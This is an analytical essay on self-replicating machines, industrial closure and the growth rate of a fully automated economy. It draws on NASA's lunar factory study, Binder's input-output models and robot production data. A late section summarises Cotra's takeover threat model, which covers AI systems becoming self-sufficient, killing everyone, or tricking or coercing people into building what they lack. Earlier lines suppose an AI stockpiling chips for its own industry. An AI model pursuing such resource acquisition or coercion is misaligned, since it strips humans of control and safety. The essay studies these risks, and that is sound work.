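The team picked the weight of 100 tonnes and the copying time of one year as trial values, rather than deriving them from a finished design. It chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and partly because some equipment, such as the acid plant, could not shrink much further. Its rough estimates for each subsystem added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, which is consistent with the chosen weight. The report says that the minimum size of a self-sufficient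 machine economy "remains unknown".

### The last four per cent

Closure is the share of a self-copying system's parts and materials that the system can make itself. Earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves estimated that 90 to 96% closure was possible. Engineers called the remaining items "vitamin parts". These were light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

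If a seed of mass M doubles n times with closure c, its total imports are:

(1 − c) × M × (2ⁿ − 1)

A 100-tonne seed that doubles ten times grows to 102,400 tonnes, so it adds 102,300. The imports it needs depend heavily on closure:

| Closure | Imports over ten doublings | Imports for the tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,230 tonnes | 5,120 tonnes |
| 96% | 4,092 tonnes | 2,048 tonnes |
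| 99% | 1,023 tonnes | 512 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 102 tonnes | 51 tonnes |

At 96% closure, the seed would import only 4 tonnes for its first doubling, so its dependence on imports would be easy to overlook at the start. Half of all the imports would come in the last year. If imports stopped, growth would end once stocks ran out, rather than fall by 4%, because new robots would not work without imported controllers.

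Measuring the gap by weight also understates it. The silicon wafers that chipmakers use worldwide in a year weigh only about 14,000 tonnes, but turning them into chips takes one of the world's most complex supply chains. Chips are light enough to stockpile, though. If they made up a thousandth of each machine's weight and everything else were made locally, about 100 tonnes would last for ten doublings. An AI system on Earth could buy them in advance and put off the hardest part of closure for years, although it would also need chips for its own computation as its industry grew.

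NASA's team wanted no vitamin parts at all. It aimed for 100% materials closure, meaning that the factory could get every chemical element it needed from lunar soil. The amount of soil that a factory must dig to get enough of one element for each kilogram of machine is:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the machine, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 93%. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil. A machine that was half iron would need about 4 kg of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a machine that was just 1% copper would need about 750 kg. The rarest necessary element decides how much the robots must dig, as the team's results for three lists of materials show:

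| Materials the factory uses | Number of elements | Soil needed for each kilogram of machine, at 100% closure |
|---|---|---|
| American industry, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average American consumption, 1968, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

All three lists reach 90% closure with 2 to 14 kg of soil. Freitas and Zachary (1981), two members of the study, concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10%. The alternative is to design machines around common elements. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the lunar team reached full materials closure on paper by designing out exotic elements.

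Materials would be easier to get for a seed on Earth, because geological processes have already concentrated them. Less than 2 kg of ore containing 0.6% copper would replace the 750 kg of soil. But copper, iron and tin ores rarely lie in the same place, so the seed would need several mines and transport between them, or a good supply of scrap.

### Tools to make the tools

Having every element does not mean having every part. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, the factory must make all its components and also all the tools that make them. Each new tool has parts of its own, some of which may need further tools. NASA states the condition for this to end: each part must require, on average, fewer than one new kind of part. If a seed starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each requires m new kinds, the full list is:

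1,000 / (1 − m)

The seed needs 2,000 kinds of part if m is 0.5 and 20,000 if m is 0.95. If m is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. The list must be finite, because the world economy makes all its own machines, but the seed could still be as small as a warehouse or as large as a continent.

Chips show how much the answer depends on the level of technology. NASA's main table lists 3 tonnes for making electronics, while Freitas and Merkle cite an appendix to the same study that gives 7 tonnes for the chip plant. Either figure might have been reasonable in 1980, when a good processor had tens of thousands of transistors. A single EUV lithography machine weighs about 180 tonnes, more than the whole lunar seed, without counting the factories of ASML's suppliers. Old-fashioned chips could control a furnace or a mining robot, but they could not run a large AI model at a useful speed.

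A country that imports little gives a very rough upper limit on the size of the seed. In 1950 the United States had about 150 million people and imported goods worth only about 3% of its output, although these included natural rubber, tin and most of its manganese. Much of its industry fed, housed and entertained people, which a machine economy would not have to do. The smallest seed for technology of that period should therefore be much smaller than the United States, but nobody knows how much smaller.

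### Starting with cruder machines

A seed does not have to copy itself straight away. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a lunar industry that starts too small to copy itself and improves over several generations. The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people operate from Earth.

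These machines can produce only poor alloys, so the second generation is cruder than the first and weighs 2.5 times as much for the same work. Metzger and colleagues compare it to the machinery of the 1700s. Later generations add plastics, better metals and larger plants. At first, complete electronics boxes come from Earth, then only the chips. The fourth generation builds simple lithography machines that contain imported chips, and the fifth uses these machines to make chips on the Moon. By the sixth, the industry makes everything it needs.

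The fastest version builds a new generation of equipment every two years. It needs 41 tonnes from Earth and ends with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. A slower version needs only 12 tonnes from Earth but ends with 156 tonnes and 60 robots. Electronics make up about 5% of the weight of the first set of equipment, and if the lunar industry never made its own, the cargo from Earth would grow exponentially.

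Metzger and colleagues give the most explicit version of the argument that a machine with the designs could rebuild industry quickly. They expect lunar industry to retrace three centuries of development in a few decades because people on Earth already know how everything works. But their spreadsheet tracks weight, energy and production time, not individual parts. They also set the rise in the share of electronics made on the Moon, from 90% to 100%, as a target. The model therefore shows what would follow if lunar industry could make everything it needs, without establishing that this is possible.

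The projected growth also depends on printing speed and solar power. The fast version assumes each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers managed 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At that speed a generation could take ten years instead of two, though casting parts in moulds would help. If the solar cells had power for 40% of the time instead of 70%, the final industry would be less than a tenth as large. Metzger and colleagues thought most of the technical progress had to come in robot automation and 3D printing. Better AI would help robots work without an operator, but would not by itself make a printer lay down metal faster.

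*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), a later paper on the cost of such a programme, calls it highly desirable to do this work beside a human outpost. This is a sensible precaution. On Earth, hired mechanics could give a seed the same help.

### Printers, robots and a toaster

The best-known machine that makes parts of itself is a desktop 3D printer. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in 2005 and gave away the designs. By 2008 one of the printers had made a set of plastic parts for a second, which began printing parts for a third. The early models could make roughly half of their own parts, not counting fasteners. Owners bought the motors, metal rods, heaters and circuit boards, and assembled the printer by hand. The design spread around the world because the purchased parts were cheap and easy to buy.

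Factories have used robots to make robots for over 40 years. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the robot maker Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open near Lake Yamanaka in Japan. The company planned to make $70 million worth of robots and other equipment there in the first year, with 100 supervisors. Within five years it hoped to make $300 million worth with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce. But such a plant automates only the last steps, machining and assembly, and its steel, bearings and chips still come from other firms.

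In 2009 the British designer Thomas Thwaites, then a student in London, set out to make a toaster himself from raw materials. He took apart one of the cheapest on sale, which cost £3.94, and found about 400 parts. He limited his own version to steel, copper, nickel, plastic and mica, a mineral that insulates the heating element. He collected iron ore, mica and copper-rich water from old British mines. His first attempt to smelt iron failed, but he succeeded with a microwave oven. He could not get crude oil to make plastic, so he melted down scrap plastic, and he took his nickel from Canadian coins. The toaster took nine months and cost nearly £1,200. When he plugged it into the mains, it worked for about five seconds before the element melted.

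Thwaites was one person with almost no training in metallurgy, so his toaster is weak evidence of what a capable engineer could do. The American machinist David Gingery got much further. In books published from 1980 onwards, he showed hobbyists how to melt scrap aluminium over charcoal, cast the parts of a lathe, and use the lathe to help make a milling machine and other tools. He too bought motors and steel bars. Both men did best with materials that industry had already refined, and an AI system rebuilding industry on Earth would have plenty of those.

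### Seeds that weigh a trillionth of a gram

Living cells show how small a self-copying system can be. A gut bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, carries a genome of about 4.6 million letters, and can copy itself in 20 minutes in a warm broth. It makes all its own parts from simple chemicals. If nothing limited it, one bacterium would become 100 tonnes of bacteria after 67 doublings, in less than a day, but in practice it soon runs out of food.

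Small replicators are fast partly because of geometry. To copy itself, a machine must take in its own weight in material. That weight is proportional to the cube of the machine's length, while the surface through which the material enters is proportional to the square. If material passes through the surface at a fixed speed, the time needed is proportional to length, so a machine a thousandth as long would need a thousandth of the time.

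This is one reason Forethought's research note on the industrial explosion, by Davidson and Hadshar, ends with a stage of nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build a very wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar use organisms to estimate how fast such machines might multiply. Bacteria double in hours but may be too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. The note takes days or weeks as a reasonable limit on the doubling time of machines that could eventually make everything else.

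The analogy is better evidence that replicators could multiply quickly than that they could make useful things. A rat makes only more rats, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that nobody can program a fruit fly the way people program computers. Biotechnology firms have had some success with the simplest organisms. Since 1982 they have sold human insulin made by bacteria that carry the gene for it, an example of von Neumann's extra product. But the bacteria grow in steel tanks, and other equipment has to purify the insulin. Engineering cells to build power lines would be a much larger step than engineering them to make a different protein.

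### How much would have to be tried?

The engineer Eric Drexler, who did the most to develop the idea of atomic-scale factories, argued that machines could hold reactive molecules precisely in place to build hard materials as accurately as cells build proteins. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, replied in 2001 that the tools would be too thick to fit around a single reaction and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler pointed out that enzymes position molecules without such tools. Smalley answered that known enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems might become, and recommended funding research that could lead to experimental demonstrations.

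Yudkowsky's bypass depends on how far a superhuman designer could get without those demonstrations. There is a good case that the designer would need fewer of them than people do. The laws that govern molecules are known, and software can already predict the shape of most proteins and design new ones. A laboratory can also test thousands of small samples at once, and a failed protein costs far less than a failed blast furnace.

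Work on simple cells suggests that even the smallest seed would need many parts. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other cell known to grow by itself in the laboratory. Their first design, based mainly on existing knowledge of biology, did not produce a living cell. They succeeded after several rounds of design and testing, and still did not know what 149 of the genes did. A better theorist might have needed fewer rounds, but the missing facts had not been written down anywhere. The team could make the whole genome from bottled chemicals, but to bring it to life they had to put it into an existing bacterium, which served as the builder in von Neumann's scheme.

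Builders of that kind are cheap and easy to find, unlike chip factories. An AI system that wanted to extend biology would need a good laboratory, some staff or robots, and time for experiments, which is far less than a copy of world industry. It would need much more if the technology had to work outside water or at high temperatures, because it could not use a builder from nature there. Davidson and Hadshar place nanotechnology after the automated factories, and they expect a lack of equipment for experiments to hold back some technologies until those factories exist. They allow that AI might develop nanotechnology sooner, and then the seed could be very small. If their usual order is right, machines would have to rebuild industry without nanotechnology, which would speed it up only afterward.

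## How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

Suppose machines could do every job in mining, manufacturing and construction, including building more machines. How fast industry grew would then depend on how quickly its physical capital could copy itself. Economists can estimate that speed from official statistics on what each industry buys and what equipment it owns.

### The arithmetic of reinvestment

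Take an economy with a single product that serves as both material and machinery. For every dollar of yearly output, it uses up a dollars' worth of the product as inputs and needs v dollars' worth as capital. A share δ of the capital wears out each year. After replacing the inputs and the worn-out capital, the economy has 1 − a − δv dollars left. Each extra dollar of yearly output needs v dollars of new capital, so if the economy reinvests everything it has left, it grows at the rate:

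g = (1 − a)/v − δ

With a = 0.5, v = 0.6 and δ = 0.07, g is 0.76 a year. Output then doubles every (ln 2)/0.76 years, or about 11 months.

Real economies don't grow like this because new machines need new workers. In Hall and Jones's production function, doubling capital with the same workers raises output by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). If the workers are robots, factories can make them too, so doubling capital doubles output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023), finds that this result holds across most standard growth models. Automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research.

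New capital also takes time to build. If it takes L years, the machines that start work today came out of the output of L years ago, which was smaller by a factor of e^(gL). The delay therefore has the same effect as multiplying v by e^(gL):

g = (1 − a)/(v e^(gL)) − δ

In the example, a three-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 13, and a one-year delay lengthens it to about 18. The effect of a delay is limited because an economy that grows more slowly loses less by waiting.

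In an economy with many industries, growth also depends on the mix of products. Suppose one industry makes materials, another makes machines, and nothing wears out. The materials industry uses 20 cents of materials per dollar of output, and the machine industry uses 40 cents. Both need $1 of machines for every $1 of yearly output. This economy grows fastest when it makes $2 of machines for each $1 of materials. The materials then just meet both industries' needs (0.20 + 2 × 0.40 = 1), and the $2 of new machines adds two-thirds to the $3 of machines already in use, so output doubles in about 12 and a half months. An economy that made $1 of each would have materials left over but too few machines, and would grow at a yearly rate of only one-half until it had built up its machine industry.

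Wassily Leontief, an economist, developed the tables that extend this calculation to a whole country in the 1930s. An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Let x be the list of all industries' outputs. Let A, D and K be tables of what each industry uses up, what it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and what capital it holds, all per dollar of output. If the economy reinvests everything:

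x = Ax + Dx + gKx

John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can grow, now called the Von Neumann growth rate. It is the value of g that solves the equation with sensible outputs for every industry. The same solution gives the best mix of products.

### American industry without workers

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the United States in a series of posts. In the first part, Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, used official tables for 398 industries in 2017, together with data on their equipment and how fast it wears out. He assumed that every industry keeps its 2017 production methods but replaces its workers with robots and computers. He then added costs and delays one at a time. His growth rates correspond to these doubling times, in months:

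| Costs included so far | Plants keep their present hours | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Twice the capital for mining and fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could do maintenance faster than people but machines would still need to cool down.

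Robots add little to the doubling time because Binder assumes they are cheap. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four people by working around the clock. A $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, does the thinking of about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates differ by up to a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time for plants that run day and night rises from 11 months to 18. Binder's later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), says that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth, but in his table it cuts the growth rate by about 40%.

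Poorer ores matter much less. When the share of metal in rock halves, miners must process twice as much rock, so they need roughly twice as much capital per tonne of metal. Binder estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne if the economy doubled in size and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. But mining is only about 1% of output, and he puts the effect of poorer metal ores on the yearly growth rate at about 0.02.

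Trammell and Korinek show that fixed natural resources would eventually slow growth in an economy with unchanging technology. In their model, if resources earn 5% of income, output per unit of capital falls by about 11% each time the capital stock grows tenfold (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), so growth would slow only slightly over the first few doublings. They put the actual share of resources below 5%.

Oil is a more serious constraint. Building four times the present capital stock would largely exhaust the world's oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. An economy that ran only on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the prices Binder expects in 2030, would take about 18 months to double, even before accounting for delays and consumption. The corresponding figure for nuclear power is about 17 months. When a reader objected that four hours of storage is far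 too little for a reliable supply, Binder agreed. In his essay, he estimates that an electrified economy's doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

The table assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The figure for buildings is plausible because builders tie up capital gradually, so a year-long project has an average delay of about six months. One month for equipment looks short, since the work on a large power transformer alone takes 7 to 14 months. But Binder also tried six months for equipment and a year for buildings, which raises the doubling time from 11 months to about 15. He leaves out queues for equipment, which is reasonable for an economy that has already built enough transformer factories, but not for one that is just starting.

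Consumption slows growth more than any of these. According to the essay, an economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months. The goods going to people would double at the same rate, so living standards could keep rising.

The results do not depend much on American data. Binder repeated the simplest version of the calculation, in which labour is free, for other rich countries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he distrusts, doubling times range from one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany.

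### Several years to the first doubling

These rates apply to an economy that already makes the mix of products that allows the fastest growth, which no country does. To reach that mix, the United States would have to raise machinery from 1.1% of output to about 17%, construction from under 5% to almost 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%.

Binder therefore modelled the transition, this time with 71 industries. Each year, a planner decides which industries to expand, but must not let consumption fall below its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small and the planner can invest heavily in them. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder uses them as his best single measure of the economy's size. If the planner invests at most half of output and new capital takes six months to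 come into use, utilities double after 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later.

Demolishing offices and shops for their materials would save a few months at most. People still use many of them, and houses and shops contain little that a factory needs.

Four years for the first doubling is still extremely fast, since output growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. But the model assumes that machines can do every job from the first day and that somebody directs investment with perfect foresight. It also counts time from the point when AI can do all this work, so it doesn't predict the calendar year in which output would double.

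### Doubling faster than once a year

In their research note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that a robot workforce would take about a year to double for the first time. They use a rougher method, asking how long existing physical technology would take to copy itself if AI did all the thinking and robots did the manual work. They expect later doublings to be faster, partly because of experience curves, the tendency of many products to become cheaper by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number ever made doubles.

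Suppose the robot workforce first doubled in 12 months and each later doubling took 20% less time than the one before. The second doubling would take 9.6 months and the third 7.7. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take about four and a half years, and the next would take less than six weeks. Because this pattern implies infinitely many robots after five years, the doubling time would have to stop shrinking at some limit, such as the days or weeks that Davidson and Hadshar infer from organisms. The 20% is only illustrative, and a learning curve measured while a product is new may flatten as the product's cost approaches that of its raw materials.

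Binder finds that even familiar technology could shorten doubling times to between four and eight months. Present methods save labour, which would become cheap, and use long-lasting machines, which are a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Factories would no longer need canteens, payroll departments or most of their offices. Older production methods would also help. If labour were free, the American economy of 1947 would have a Von Neumann growth rate more than twice that of 2017, because industry has since replaced workers with expensive machines.

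In the fourth part, he looks for the limit that energy sets on growth. He considers thin solar panels that last one year instead of 25, and estimates that such a power system could copy itself in weeks, even counting the factories that make the panels. Energy therefore need not hold growth to one doubling a year. But chips and robots have much longer supply chains, and he leaves open whether they could keep up.

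### Could chip factories keep up?

One reader of Binder's first part argued that chips rather than energy could be the main bottleneck, because doubling the output of leading-edge fabs every year might be very hard with present technology. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on them. He added that a larger chip industry could compensate for longer delays. But he had not studied chips in detail, and he acknowledged that one of the broader categories in the tables might contain an unnoticed bottleneck.

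Tables measured in dollars would treat $250 million of ordinary chipmaking tools as equivalent to one EUV lithography machine. This is a real weakness, because ASML cannot use extra money to build more EUV machines until Zeiss has made the mirrors. A missing part can still stop production when it is a small share of total cost, if nothing can replace it.

Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to mass-produce. According to Binder, the economy would still double in about 18 months or less if those chips made computing ten times as expensive, even if robots also cost ten times as much. He concedes that a thousandfold increase could severely limit growth, though he thinks the cost would soon fall.

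### Weak links

Some economists expect far slower growth because they doubt that machines will take over every task. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), production requires many tasks, and plenty of one is a poor substitute for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of:

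(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is set at 0.3. Office and other mental work accounts for about a third of American costs, so doing all of it instantly and for free would raise output by less than a fifth. If machines could do 95% of all tasks on the same terms, output would rise to 3.6 times its current level.

Binder's essay gets a much larger number for the same case. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone else could move to the remaining tasks. The two results are compatible because Jones and Tonetti's formula keeps the amount of work in the remaining tasks fixed, while Binder lets it rise 20-fold. In Jones and Tonetti's model the two effects multiply, so output could rise about 72-fold (20 × 3.6) if every worker were equally good at the remaining tasks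 and had the equipment to do them. The true figure would be lower, at least for some years, because most accountants, for example, would need retraining before they could rewire a building.

Jones and Tonetti's full simulations do let workers move, and growth still picks up slowly. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, but only if machines eventually do every essential task. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows that growth in the model becomes explosive once machines take over the last human task. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects growth to speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of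 weak links.

The timing depends on uncertain data. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. Their lower estimate is that machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation actually went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that estimate falls to 0.1 percentage points.

The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues that the disagreement is almost entirely about when general-purpose robots will arrive. Its author expects them around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He adds that σ largely stops mattering once human labour is no longer a weak link. This seems right. Jones and Tonetti give good reasons to expect a nearly automated economy to grow much more slowly than a fully automated one, but their model agrees with Binder's about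 what happens after full automation.

### When intelligence runs out of things to direct

A related model separates thinking from physical work. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that AI can expand as fast as computing does, while machines, buildings and human workers cannot. In an article for Transformer, *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they define the intelligence sector as everything people could do remotely by processing information, and the physical sector as everything else.

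A simple version shows why the gains level off. Let P be the amount of physical work and I the amount of intelligence, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of one-half:

Y = 2/(1/P + 1/I)

If intelligence and physical work both start at 1, output is 1. With physical work unchanged, ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82, and a million times as much raises it to just under 2. The limit would be much higher if intelligence could easily replace physical work, but Kording told Penn Today that the two are "not very substitutable".

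This is good evidence against expecting software alone to cause an explosion of output. It does not contradict Binder, because the ceiling in the example is 2P, and his robots and factories increase P. An AI system could also get more from the existing P by directing workers better, but that would raise the ceiling once instead of letting it double repeatedly.

### Buyers and governments

Some of Binder's readers asked who would buy all this output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. For the first few doublings, buyers would be easy to find. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. After that, he expects rivalry to keep investment high. A government that feared its neighbour's army would have a strong reason to reinvest, because a country that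 reinvested less would soon fall behind. If two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested only half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years (e^0.8 ≈ 2.2).

Binder makes a similar argument about regulation. A country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them, so "Someone would say yes." But a willing government would still need the equipment, as China's lack of EUV machines shows. A few governments that control scarce parts of the supply chain could probably delay an industrial explosion elsewhere, at least until other countries learned to make those parts. Whether they would agree to do so depends on politics, which input-output tables do not measure. Grilo (2026), in a comment on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown that an industrial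 explosion is possible, but thinks we can learn very little from his analysis about how likely one is.

### Firms that already know how

Binder's calculation assumes full automation and the know-how to run every industry. The tables record what American firms bought in 2017 and how much they produced with it. Those firms had experienced staff, working machines and reliable suppliers. A newcomer could buy the same things and produce less, as Rapidus may be finding with its memory cells.

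Lower efficiency alone would not prevent fast growth. According to Hall and Jones's figures, the Soviet Union in 1988 needed about 50% more capital than the United States for each unit of output. Raising v by the same proportion in the one-product example, from 0.6 to 0.9, lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 17.

A missing industry would be a greater problem, because the equation requires every essential input. Binder's main model assumes a closed economy, which must make all its own inputs, and starts with American industry already in place. The model gives good evidence that physical capital need not be slow to copy once an automated economy is complete. It does not show that a newcomer could assemble such an economy or become able to make all its own inputs.

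In Binder's simplest model of the transition, starting small hardly matters because growth is exponential. Total output would double in about 12 years even if investors put just 0.1% of American output a year into an automated sector. But 0.1% is roughly $30 billion a year, about a ninth of the planned cost of TSMC's site in Arizona. A sector of that size could not contain its own copy of every industry, so for its first few years it would have to buy chips, turbines and much else from factories that people run.

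## How soon could machines keep industry running without people?

A small automated sector that bought its chips and turbines from human-run factories would still depend on the people in them. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, describes the stage at which that dependence would end. Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient if they, together with their chips, robots, factories and power stations, could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

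Such systems would have to keep the power on and repair whatever broke. They could multiply at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and build more data centres and power stations. The definition depends on both what machines are already doing and what they could do. If people still maintained the grid on the day they died, a model with the skill to replace them might not be able to build enough robots before the power failed.

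Cotra studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and she treats self-sufficiency as a condition for a takeover in which they kill everyone. Machines that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would soon lose their own power supply. That risk would deter only a system that wants to survive and judges its position correctly, so it makes human extinction before that point less likely without ruling it out.

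AI systems could take power without being self-sufficient. Cotra accepts that they might control the world while people still did essential physical work, or might trick or force people into building what the machines lacked. She therefore expects milestones short of self-sufficiency to be more relevant to policy. Governments could track how many people a given population of AI systems needs, and whether those people must be experts or could just follow instructions. If a few thousand were enough, an AI system would have to win over or coerce only a small group.

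In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can only just keep it producing without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow it more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would speed it up. Farming has not reached even adequacy, because tractors and harvesters raise yields enormously but would stop without farmers. Barely self-sufficient AI corresponds to adequacy in making AI itself, from chips to power. That point might go unnoticed, since no company would hand over a chip factory to machines that could only just run it.

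### Ten years or fifty

Cotra debated the timing in 2026 with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in the Asterisk magazine interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* She calls self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening. His median estimate is 50 years.

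Lee and Cotra disagree less about software than these numbers suggest. Lee has said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. But he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed. If good enough software and a good enough robot prototype both arrived in 2034, self-sufficient AI would follow in about 2036 on her assumption and between 2044 and 2054 on his.

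Lee argues from products he has covered as a reporter. Six years before the interview, he watched Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunches around a university campus, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They needed no obvious breakthrough, and the company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but predicting how long the remaining 1% would take proved very hard.

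Cotra expects faster adoption because the AI industry is keen on new technology, lightly regulated and already trying to automate itself. That describes AI companies and chip designers well, but it is much less true of the mines, power lines and chemical plants that self-sufficient AI would also need.

### Better minds or better hands

Cotra thinks today's robots are held back more by their minds than their bodies, as self-driving cars were. Lee thinks the bodies are also a long way behind, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, brought up an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so robots have little touch data to learn from. Others answer that robots could use different sensors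 instead, as self-driving cars use lasers to make up for cameras that see less well than eyes.

Having a person operate a robot by remote control can help show whether the robot's body or its software is the problem. If the person can do the job through the robot's arms, the body is good enough and the problem is in the software. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) found problems of both kinds. Engineers trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, to pack goods in a working factory. Success rates were lower than they had hoped. Many failures happened because the cameras had a poor view of the objects, but the arm's position also made some useful motions awkward or impossible for the human operator demonstrating the task.

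Better software can make crude robot hands much more capable. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* describes robots from Physical Intelligence turning a small key in a lock, washing a frying pan and turning a sock right side out. The company says nobody was steering them. The robots have simple grippers instead of fingers, and the gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve.

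Tesla is having trouble with both the hands and the AI of its humanoid robot, Optimus. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that an Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the hardest parts, along with custom gears that may not be reliable. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear. He also said the AI still needs work. Tesla has no fleet of robots collecting data as its cars do, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise.

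Cotra's view looks right for warehouses and simple assembly, where a gripper is often enough. Lee's concern applies more to repairing a turbine or a lithography machine, which self-sufficient AI would also have to do.

### How many robots, and for what?

Manufacturers are shipping far more humanoids than a year ago, though counts differ. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts worldwide shipments at about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. The Chinese company AgiBot says it shipped 9,700 in that half-year and had 43.1% of the market, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Those numbers imply a total of about 22,500. The head of a Chinese industry group gave a much higher figure, more than 40,000 for China alone, but the group did not disclose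 how it counted, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The two lower totals roughly agree, so they are probably closer to the truth.

Unitree shipped 5,511 humanoid robots in 2025, according to its listing prospectus. UBTECH's filings show that it sold 1,079 full-size ones that year for about 820 million yuan, including services. That is roughly $110,000 each, more than three times what Binder assumed a robot body would cost in his model of an automated economy.

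By TechNode's count, robot shipments are doubling about every six months. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) found the same pace for 2022 to 2025 and estimated that 16,000 robots were produced in 2025. Reaching 100 million a year from there would take between 12 and 13 doublings. That is a little over six years at the present pace, or more than 12 years at one doubling a year.

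Denain and Rivière do not treat the present growth in humanoid production as a reliable guide, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. If robots could suddenly do most manual work at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The scarcest component would be the reducer, a precision gearbox that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Their estimates assume that people manage the expansion and that robots don't help build more robots, so a capable AI might exceed them.

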